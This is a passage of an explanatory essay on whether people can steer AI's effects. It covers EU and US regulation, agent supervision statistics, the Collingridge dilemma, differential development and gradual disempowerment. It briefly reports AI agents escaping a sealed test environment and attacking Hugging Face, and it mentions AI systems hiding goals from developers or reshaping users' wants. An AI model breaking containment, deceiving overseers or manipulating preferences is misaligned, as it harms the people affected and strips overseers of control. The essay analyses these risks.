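| US and Chinese governments | Make agreements with each other | Agreed on talks and an incident channel | No known effect on any AI system |
| US Congress | Ban or license AI systems | Received a bill | Nothing in law |

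The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers over general-purpose models, though developers don't need permission to release one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million.

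The Commission has begun to use some of these powers. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes questions the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain and test their models. According to a Reuters summary, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

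Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a sealed environment, so the company could argue that it never tested them in real-world conditions. On that reading, a developer has more duties when it tests a model openly than when its agents escape from a sealed environment.

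The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if development were always exempt. The reply is stronger for a model already on sale in Europe than for an experimental one that nobody outside the company can use, and several of the worst incidents involved experimental models. Even if the Commission won, keeping a product out of the European market would only put pressure on the company, because it would not contain a different model in a Californian laboratory.

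Talks between the United States and China have produced fewer enforceable commitments. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

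US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden that affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so each could quote the other's statement. That commitment was narrower, and neither side could inspect the other's compliance.

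An unwritten understanding may still help, because officials who believe in it can plan around it and complain if the other side ignores it. The incident channel could be more useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the caller would first need to know about the break-in, and OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face.

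In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the definitions would cover existing systems. Such laws are often hard to draft because a broad definition bans products that millions of people use, while one limited to systems far beyond today's may take effect too late.

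The bill has not passed, and if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. A failed bill can influence later ones by making a less sweeping version look moderate, but it gives officials no power over developers.

### How people delegate and supervise

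Individuals have fewer formal powers but make many more decisions. OODA Loop's *Agency and Agents* points out that, until recently, someone using AI usually had to decide what work to give it. That is no longer always true, but the user still decides whether to turn an agent on, what it can access and how closely to watch it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

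The most likely explanation is that people stop approving every step and watch for problems instead. That can be a sensible way to supervise, but we can't tell from the figures whether users catch the mistakes that matter. Users may interrupt more often because they are paying more attention, or because they are giving the agent harder tasks, where it makes more mistakes.

Anthropic also examined the actions of agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% of the actions came from agents with some human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible, or 8,000 in every million. A Claude model made these estimates from records that don't show every check customers carry out elsewhere.

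People do not always delegate more over time. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of conversations on its Claude app in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. In data from that November, conversations in which people worked through a task with the model again made up about half of the total. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software delegated much more, with automation making up 77% of their use.

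Delegating to a machine can also make people more willing to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, which gave them a reason to lie. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only had to choose how far the machine should favour profit over accuracy, between 12% and 16% were honest.

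These were small sums in an artificial game, and the participants knew that a false report would do little harm. But the differences are large, and they come from a decision about the interface. A company that designs expense-claim software could ask employees to state what they spent, or offer a setting called "maximise my refund", which would let them cheat without writing down a lie.

People may also misjudge what they gain by using AI. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to how they affect developers' speed in late 2026. The misjudgment is more likely to persist than the slowdown, because a person who delegates a task never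 sees how long it would have taken without the agent.

### Choices at work

Microsoft argues in an essay on AI and human agency that a few companies determine what models can do, but managers and employees determine how the models change work. In the essay's example, data scientist Alex Farach directed a set of AI agents to look for patterns and spent more time on what the results meant for the company. Farach could have ended up checking automated reports instead.

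The example shows that a job can change in more than one way, but not how many employees can choose how theirs changes. Microsoft sells AI to employers, and Farach worked for a team that valued the new role. A call-centre worker whose employer measures calls per hour has much less choice. The essay concedes that leaders have more power because they set the incentives, and warns that fewer people will practise making decisions if companies automate without planning for it.

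An employer can use its power over workloads to give staff enough time to supervise agents properly. Suppose a hospital expects each nurse to review 60 suggestions from an agent in an hour, a number the nurse can complain about but usually can't change. Each suggestion then gets one minute at most, even if hospital policy requires human judgement. If careful review takes three minutes, the hospital has to cut the number to 20, hire more staff or let the agent handle the low-risk cases alone.

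### What experts expected in 2022

In the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts how much control people would have over decisions in 2035. Pew's *The Future of Human Agency* reports that 56% of the 540 respondents expected that smart machines would not be designed to let people easily control most decisions made with technology, while 44% expected that they would.

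Pew's percentages describe only the invited experts who chose to reply. The margin of error for a random sample of 540, about four percentage points, doesn't apply here because people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The question also combines several things, since a person could easily control a music app but have no control over a mortgage decision.

The written answers are more useful than the split because they describe mechanisms that people can check. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future predicted that many people would believe they were in control while choosing from a list that a machine had narrowed. He thought this would do little harm if people could override the system and choose something not on the list. A bank or a hospital can test this by tracking how often anyone uses the override and what happens when they do.

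Neil Davies warned that when autonomous systems are everywhere, their operators hide failures that others could learn from. The gap between the incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators and those it disclosed publicly fits this warning. Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at SRI International, doubted that self-driving cars would operate at scale outside controlled conditions until AI became highly reliable. Waymo now has thousands of cars but runs them only in selected areas, so his forecast has held up fairly well so far.

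The Silicon Valley forecaster Paul Saffo thought that AI systems would never be truly autonomous, because they would always work for someone other than the user. Stephen Downes similarly expected companies to have no incentive to give individuals control. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield instead expected powerful machines to reflect democratic principles, because democracy is more stable than autocracy. Saffo and Downes were predicting what companies will do if left alone, but Hadfield's forecast depends on what voters and governments do about it.

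### When everyone delegates and everyone loses

Even fully informed people with complete control over their own agents can produce a result that none of them wants. For example, 21 people looking for work in the same field might each be able to have an agent send out hundreds of applications. Each person who does this gains a benefit of 10, but the extra applications clog employers' systems and leave each of the other 20 people worse off by 1.

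Suppose each of 21 people can delegate to an AI agent, and doing so gains that person 10 but loses each of the others 1. Whatever the others do, a person ends up 10 better off by delegating, so everyone does it. Each person then gains 10, loses 20 and ends at −10, whereas everyone would have ended at zero if nobody had delegated.

No one in the example is careless or mistaken. A person who refuses to use an agent out of concern for the others spares them a total of 20, but gives up 10 and is still harmed by everyone else's agents. Advice to "use AI responsibly" will therefore have little effect unless people care a good deal about the others or expect them to follow it too.

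A ban would return everyone's payoff to zero, but a rule about how people delegate could do better. Suppose checking each application before it goes out lowers the sender's payoff by 2 and reduces the harm to each other person from 1 to 0.3. Nobody would do this on their own, because only other people benefit from the sender's checking. If a rule requires everyone to check, each person gets 10 − 2 − (20 × 0.3) = 2.

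| Arrangement | Result for each person |
|---|---|
| Everyone delegates freely | −10 |
| Nobody delegates | 0 |
| Everyone delegates with checks | 2 |
| 15 delegate with checks, 6 delegate freely | −2.2 for the 15 and 0.5 for the 6 |

In the last case the rule covers only 15 people, perhaps because the other six live in another country. The 15 are still much better off than without the rule, but they can see that the six are doing better and will press for an exemption. A regional AI law can face the same pressure for exemptions even if it benefits the region's residents.

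Enforcement has to make breaking the rule unattractive. Skipping the checks saves 2, so if inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to be more than 8. Enforcing a complete ban at the same rate of detection would take a fine of more than 40. A norm can deter violations without inspectors, but only if other people can find out about them and violators lose enough standing when they do. Employers who can't tell which applications came from agents will have trouble helping to enforce either a rule or a norm.

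Real cases also differ in whether delegation hurts anyone else. If driverless taxis crash less than human drivers do, a passenger who takes one on a city street makes other road users safer, and a ban would put them at more risk. On a freeway with a closed lane, taking one may endanger the road crew. The DMV's restriction roughly follows this difference, since it keeps the cars off freeways but allows them on city streets.

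### Voters and insiders

Governments make rules of this kind, and a vote can be worth casting for the sake of others even though it rarely decides who governs. Suppose a vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate's AI policy would be worth $100 to each of 40 million people. The vote's total expected benefit is then $400, of which the voter's own share is a thousandth of a cent. This assumes that the voter can tell which policy is better, and the candidates will also differ on issues other than AI.

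Californians also elect their attorney general, so they have some influence over whether the state sues companies such as OpenAI. They can write to legislators and testify at hearings. This probably matters most for technical rules that get little public attention, such as what counts as a reportable incident, because a legislator may hear from only a handful of people outside the industry.

A few people inside AI companies have influence well beyond their own use of AI. They may know about an incident months before a regulator does, or a test may need their approval. In a sudden crisis, one person's refusal can matter a great deal, as Petrov's may have in 1983. More often, an insider can warn managers, tell a regulator, persuade colleagues or leave. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead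 to an irreversible loss of control.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report them, but it may not cover a salesperson who happens to see something alarming. An insider who stays silent to keep a job also faces a version of the 21-person problem, because that person alone would bear the harm of speaking up, mostly for the benefit of strangers.

Insiders have more power when they act together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, so the protest changed Google's conduct much more than the military's capabilities. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

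## Whether anyone can tell which choices lead to good outcomes

The ability to change an outcome is of little use to people who can't tell which changes would improve it. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven changed what their company did, but it is much less clear whether they made anyone safer. The companies that took over the drone contract may have been more careful or less careful than Google.

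David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. He thought that people seldom manage both at the same time.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the leaded petrol or the effects on social life. By the time these were obvious, so many other things depended on cars that changing them had become slow and expensive.

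Many effects appear late because they depend on scale. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that they become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. One agent sending out job applications doesn't overwhelm a hiring system, just as one car doesn't cause smog. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

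Someone also has to look for the harm and report it accurately. In the 1930s one scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment, and regulators relied on his findings to decide what level was safe. Genus and Stirling call that level erroneous in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They also explain Collingridge's "hedging circle", in which a forecast appears to come true because people acted on it. For example, energy planners who expected demand to grow built large power stations, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand grew.

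AI agents are easier to change than cars in one respect, since a developer can replace the model on its own servers overnight. But nobody can recall weights that a company has published, and a business that has dismissed the staff who knew how to do a job can't quickly go back to doing it without agents.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He distrusted predictions, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He therefore preferred many small units to a few large ones, and criticised nuclear power and the US space shuttle as inflexible. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests another way out, which is to study early on what futures a technology might lead to and which regulations the people living in them would accept.

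Croy objects that Collingridge's advice depends on the kind of prediction that Collingridge distrusted. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and developers can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how common and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. If people knew nothing, they might as well choose at random. But Croy thinks that with most technologies, developers know something about the consequences while they can still act on it. The designers of an electric car in 1990, for example, could foresee far more than the car makers of 1908.

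### What an uncertain guess is worth

How much does partial knowledge help? Suppose an action moves 10 percentage points of probability from path B to path A. There is a 60% chance that A is 20 units better than B, and a 40% chance that it is 20 units worse. The expected gain is:

0.10 × (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20) = 0.4 units

If people were certain that A was better, the same action would be worth 2 units, so being 60% sure gives them only a fifth of that. At even odds the expected gain is zero, however much influence they have. If they are wrong more often than right, extra influence makes things worse. In general, if s is the shift in probability, d is the difference in value between the paths and q is the chance of having picked the better one:

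expected gain = s × d × (2q − 1)

Raising q from 0.6 to 0.7 doubles the gain, and so does doubling the influence. A group whose judgment is only slightly better than chance may therefore do more good by studying the question than by recruiting supporters.

The same formula, with invented numbers, shows how the Collingridge dilemma could work in practice. The difference between the paths is still 20 units.

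| When people act | Probability they can shift | Chance they pick the better path | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 points | 52% | 0.24 |
| In between | 15 points | 70% | 1.2 |
| Late | 3 points | 95% | 0.54 |

With other numbers, acting early or late would be better. The dilemma would be as bad as it sounds only if people lost their influence before they had learned anything.

Being able to turn back also helps. Suppose people can leave path A after losing 5 units instead of 20 if it proves worse. The original action, with 60% confidence, is then worth 1 unit instead of 0.4. At 50% confidence it is still worth 0.75, so Collingridge's advice can help people who have no foresight, as long as they recognise a mistake once they have made it. Croy's objection still applies, because they need a rough idea of both losses to judge how much a way back is worth.

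### Changing the order of inventions

One of the best-known proposals for using foresight is differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the idea to the Mohists of ancient China, who developed and taught methods of defending cities in the hope of making wars of aggression impractical.

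In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe gives three kinds of example. Seatbelts make another technology safer, and inventors could have developed them before the first cars because they don't depend on the engine. A vaccine is a defence that researchers can sometimes prepare before a disease arrives. Wind and solar power are substitutes for a more harmful technology.

Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. After ten doublings, a panel costs about a tenth of its original price (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so early subsidies made solar power competitive with coal sooner.

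Sandberg's clearest current example is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which cryptographers are trying to put in place before those computers can break today's codes. The head start also gives them time to find mistakes. In 2022, the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate for a US encryption standard, and SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure. The mistake was easy to correct because SIKE was still a candidate.

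Dafoe thinks the idea is very important but sees two hurdles. The first is finding two viable paths that extra effort could affect. Knowing even one viable next step is valuable enough to build a business on, so other people are probably already looking for it. The second is predicting where each path leads, including the later technologies it makes possible.

Work on AI alignment illustrates the first hurdle. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which became essential to commercial chatbots. Dafoe thinks alignment work is a very good investment overall, but suggests that without these researchers the market might have produced something similar about two years later. He therefore favours work on problems that the market won't solve in time, such as AI systems hiding their real goals from their developers.

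*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that markets make a technology safer when customers can see the danger and are the ones at risk. This is why, after several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets supply much less safety when the harm falls on other people, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure.

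The second problem, telling which choices lead to good outcomes, is probably harder. Sandberg recounts that when someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

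People can also disagree about whether a technology raises or lowers risk, even when they understand how it works. Nielsen's examples include a missile shield, which could make an attack more likely even though it sounds purely defensive. A country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first, and its rival may attack before the shield is ready. Views can change quickly too. In 2002, Bostrom thought it desirable to reach superintelligence early, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective.

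Nielsen considers some cases clear, including aircraft safety and flame-retardant building materials. The second is a somewhat weak example, because asbestos was one of those materials, and it protected people from fire but also killed many of the people who worked with it.

### Measures that help on most paths

The best reply to Dafoe and Nielsen is that people can often make things safer without knowing which path the world will take. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better off whether a criminal, a rogue agent or a flood shuts them down. In the earlier example, a measure that added 1 unit to both paths would be worth more than twice as much as the 60% guess about which path was better. Sandberg also observes that people tend to disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good.

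Sandberg expects forecasts to be more reliable when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. General-purpose technologies such as AI are much harder to judge, but some uses of AI are more predictable than others. For example, people can more easily foresee that an agent with access to a bank account may lose money than how agents will affect democracy.

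Protective projects also need less agreement than bans. If 20 laboratories each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is worth doing, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Likewise, if 20 funders each independently have a 10% chance of supporting a good protective project, the chance that at least one supports it is about 88%. A project that only seems protective can find a funder just as easily, so funders still need to check one another's judgement.

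Some measures that seem safe however AI develops may not be. Training on human ratings made models better behaved, but it also made them far more useful and so may have sped up the AI race. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) warns that brain implants meant to help people keep up with AI could create new opportunities for misuse. It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that most first guesses about such changes were wrong and recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

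Sandbrink et al. (2024) conclude in *Risk-sensitive innovation* that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable". That seems about right, because the case is good for narrow measures that act directly on a known danger but weak for choosing between whole futures.

### What counts as a good outcome

Even with perfect forecasts, people would disagree about which future to choose, because they want different things. Barnett and colleagues, who think full automation is inevitable, also argue that it is desirable. They expect it to bring vast material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. They think it might also let people eliminate chronic pain, think better and feel more joy than they do in today's best moments. Barnett and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to delay automation to keep human labour relevant.

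Machines could provide everything on this list for people. Those who value human participation in itself would also ask what people would still do and decide. Some think a good life includes achievement and understanding as well as pleasant experiences. Others are more concerned with how a society makes its decisions. Genus and Stirling, for example, treat including and empowering the public as part of responsible innovation. On that view, something is wrong if experts choose a society's future for it, even if the public would have chosen the same one.

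Full automation is compatible with some participation. People still play chess, although computers have been better at it for decades. Parents could go on raising children and citizens could go on voting. But a nurse who wants to help patients may not be satisfied with nursing as a hobby once machines do the hospital's work. Many other jobs, though, involve little achievement or choice, and the people who do them might participate more in their communities if they had an income and free time.

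In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a different reason to doubt that abundance is enough. They argue that the best futures are a narrow target. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is above 0.9. A future is worth less than 0.5 if getting it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

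Moorhouse and MacAskill then imagine a world of 100 billion happy, free people, with no war and a restored natural environment. They argue that a flaw could still deprive this world of most of its potential value. For example, its people might mistreat huge numbers of digital minds, if such minds can have interests. Or its population might be far too small, if a larger number of flourishing people would be better. Its people might notice nothing wrong, just as many people in past societies accepted slavery.

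A simple model shows how one flaw could matter so much. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the future's value averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the possibilities has a value of only about 0.034.

The conclusion depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If the value were their average instead, a typical future would score 0.5, and a complete failure on one factor would lower the score by at most 0.2. The factors also may not be independent, since a society that thinks carefully about freedom may also think carefully about digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction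 would be better than a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful, though they add that it could still be wrong to take the gamble. Readers who find this implication absurd have some reason to doubt the way of measuring value that leads to it.

Disagreement about values makes it harder to tell which outcomes are good, and no forecast of AI's effects could resolve it. For example, a future filled with "happiness machines", beings who feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth, would be close to ideal if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if a good life also requires friendship and achievement.

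### Avoiding disasters and keeping options open

A more modest aim is to avoid outcomes that almost everyone would consider disastrous and let later generations choose among the rest. A religious conservative and a socialist want very different societies, but neither wants a pandemic that kills most of humanity. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state from which society can guide itself toward near-best outcomes, whatever they prove to be. In that state, the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

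MacAskill nevertheless thinks that avoiding disaster is not enough. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, can expect a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, of the best feasible future's value. Raising the value of that future from 10% to 11% adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, eight times as much.

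Poor foresight could cancel that advantage. If people who try to improve the future pick the right direction only 55% of the time, and their mistakes do as much harm as their successes do good, their expected benefit is only a tenth (0.55 − 0.45) of what it would be if they were always right. The eightfold advantage then shrinks to a factor of 0.8, so preventing disasters becomes the better choice for anyone who knows how to do it. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress the strongest argument against his view.

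Keeping options open also requires judgement. Croy points out that every decision closes some options and opens others, so maximizing their number makes no sense. People have to predict which options are desirable and keep those. But this takes less knowledge than choosing the best future. A legislature doesn't have to decide whether AI systems deserve rights to see that a law granting them permanent rights would be harder to correct than one that expires after ten years.

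The two parts of the modest aim can also conflict. Nielsen notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper lists surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while many people see it as a tool of tyranny. Being able to watch every laboratory and data centre would help a government stop someone from making a deadly virus, but it would also help stop citizens from replacing the government.

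## How people could lose the ability to steer

Rulers have usually had to take some account of their citizens because they needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence, and similar dependence in the economy and culture, without any AI system rebelling. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence as the economy, the state and culture come to need people less.

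Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
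5. When people lose influence in one system, it becomes harder to keep in the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues think people's ability to steer society depends more on being needed than on deliberate acts. They also think people underrate the importance of being needed, because nobody has seen a society that could do without people.

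### Why institutions have served people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. About 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. Most production is therefore done by people, for people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and can pay for it because an employer wants the customer's work.

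States have depended on people in a similar way. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive a large flow of money that doesn't come from citizens, although Norway still taxes its people and needs their work.

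A more serious objection is that being needed has often done people no good. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved. After the Black Death made workers scarce, wages rose in much of western Europe, but many landlords further east eventually tightened serfdom. People seem to gain influence when others need their cooperation and they can refuse it. This changes the second step of the argument but not the third, because refusing to work gives people no influence if their employer can do without them.

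Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas and practices that compete to spread. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with its believers, which has limited how harmful beliefs can become. That limit weakens if machines can also keep a belief in circulation. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour.

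### How the need for people could disappear

Most of the pressure to adopt AI comes from military and economic competition, which Dafoe used to explain the spread of earlier technologies. Employers also have an incentive to use AI instead of people, because they must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people but face few equivalent costs when they use AI.

Expectations can speed up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation won't train as a translator. Companies then have fewer translators to hire, which gives them another reason to use AI.

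Good wages in 2026 are weak evidence against the argument. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. This could happen because the tasks that still require people become more valuable as machines speed up the rest, until few such tasks remain.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people's spending directs 70% of an economy's output. If the economy grows tenfold while their spending only doubles, they are twice as rich but direct just 14% of it. The smaller share may not matter for goods that factories can make more of, such as medicines, but it matters a great deal for land and energy, where people would be bidding against whoever directs the other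 86%.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios commonly assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could easily be false. Mass unemployment might leave AI companies with too few customers to pay for new data centres, or bring to power a government that shuts them down. A slow process also gives people more chances to interrupt it than a sudden takeover would. But an interruption has to happen while people can still cause one, and it might only be a delay.

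### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between institutions through the same connections that people normally expect to keep them in check. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

The tobacco case also supports the opposite view, since governments eventually restricted advertising and smoking fell sharply in many countries. That took decades and relied on doctors, journalists, jurors and legislators whom the industry could not replace. The fifth step is most plausible if people lose influence in several systems at about the same time, because no strong institution would then be left to correct the weak ones. These losses could well coincide, since the same AI models can do the work of accountants, officials and journalists.

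Even successful corrections can create a new dependence. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's economic security would rest entirely on the government continuing to represent them.

### Why aligning each AI may not prevent this

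None of these steps requires an AI system to disobey. Each company's AI could faithfully pursue that company's profits, and each ministry's AI could carry out the minister's instructions, while people in general lost influence. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like that of the 21 job applicants. AI agents make phantom reservations, restaurants overbook in response, and hundreds of people go without dinner in a city with empty tables.

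In some cases, better alignment with an owner increases the danger. A conscript may refuse an order to shoot protesters, but an armed drone perfectly aligned with its government will obey it. Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore part of the check that soldiers provide. But a company and its engineers would then decide which orders to refuse, instead of thousands of separate soldiers.

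If everyone had a loyal and capable AI, people could ask their AIs to help them prevent disempowerment. This might work if the main obstacle is that people don't see what is happening or can't organise. It is less promising if the obstacle is competition, because a loyal AI might correctly advise each business owner to replace their staff before a rival does.

### Rights, advice and redesign

People who lose their jobs keep the right to vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet political parties compete hard for their support. Shareholders can receive income from companies they don't work for, and people could in principle own the AI systems and live on the proceeds.

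Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but expect them to decide less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The comparison with pensioners is also imperfect, because pensioners live in countries that depend on younger workers, many of whom are their children. Nobody knows whether a whole population of pensioners would keep its influence. Most people own little, and those who own a lot rely on courts and police to protect it. Legal rights therefore do protect people, but some more than others, and only while officials have reason to honour them.

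Capable AI can also help people use their rights, for example by explaining a 2,000-page bill to a citizen, finding the clause that affects her and drafting an objection. This helps people who lack knowledge much more than people who lack power, since advice about how to strike is no use to a worker whose employer doesn't need her. Kulveit and colleagues add that if only AI can understand how a government works, anyone reviewing its decisions will depend on more AI.

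The best answer may be to redesign institutions before people lose their bargaining power. On a large enough scale, this would be part of what Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call a Choice Transition, a lasting shift to a world whose major forces are deliberately chosen. As a small precedent, Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. In 2018 voters elected a successor who promised full payments, but dividends have mostly stayed below what the old formula would give. A government would find it harder to take away shares that people owned than to cut a yearly payment, though it could still tax or seize the shares.

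Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies, including limits on AI's influence and stronger human control over institutions, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument is theoretical. They explain how people could lose influence through steps that each look reasonable, but don't estimate how likely this is.

### When AI changes what people want

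*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) makes a separate argument that would apply even if people kept all their bargaining power. Most work on alignment judges an AI system by whether it does what people intend, but AI can also influence what they intend. A system rewarded for giving people what they want can score higher by satisfying their wants or by changing those wants so that they are easier to satisfy. If its training doesn't penalise the second method, people may end up with fewer options and still feel that they are choosing freely.

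Mitelut and colleagues support this with simulations of AI systems that recommend actions. They assume that the AI is truthful and never coerces anyone, and that it uses temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects an estimate after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of what comes next − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the system learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to future rewards. Even under these favourable conditions, researchers found that early chance differences could grow into lasting biases.

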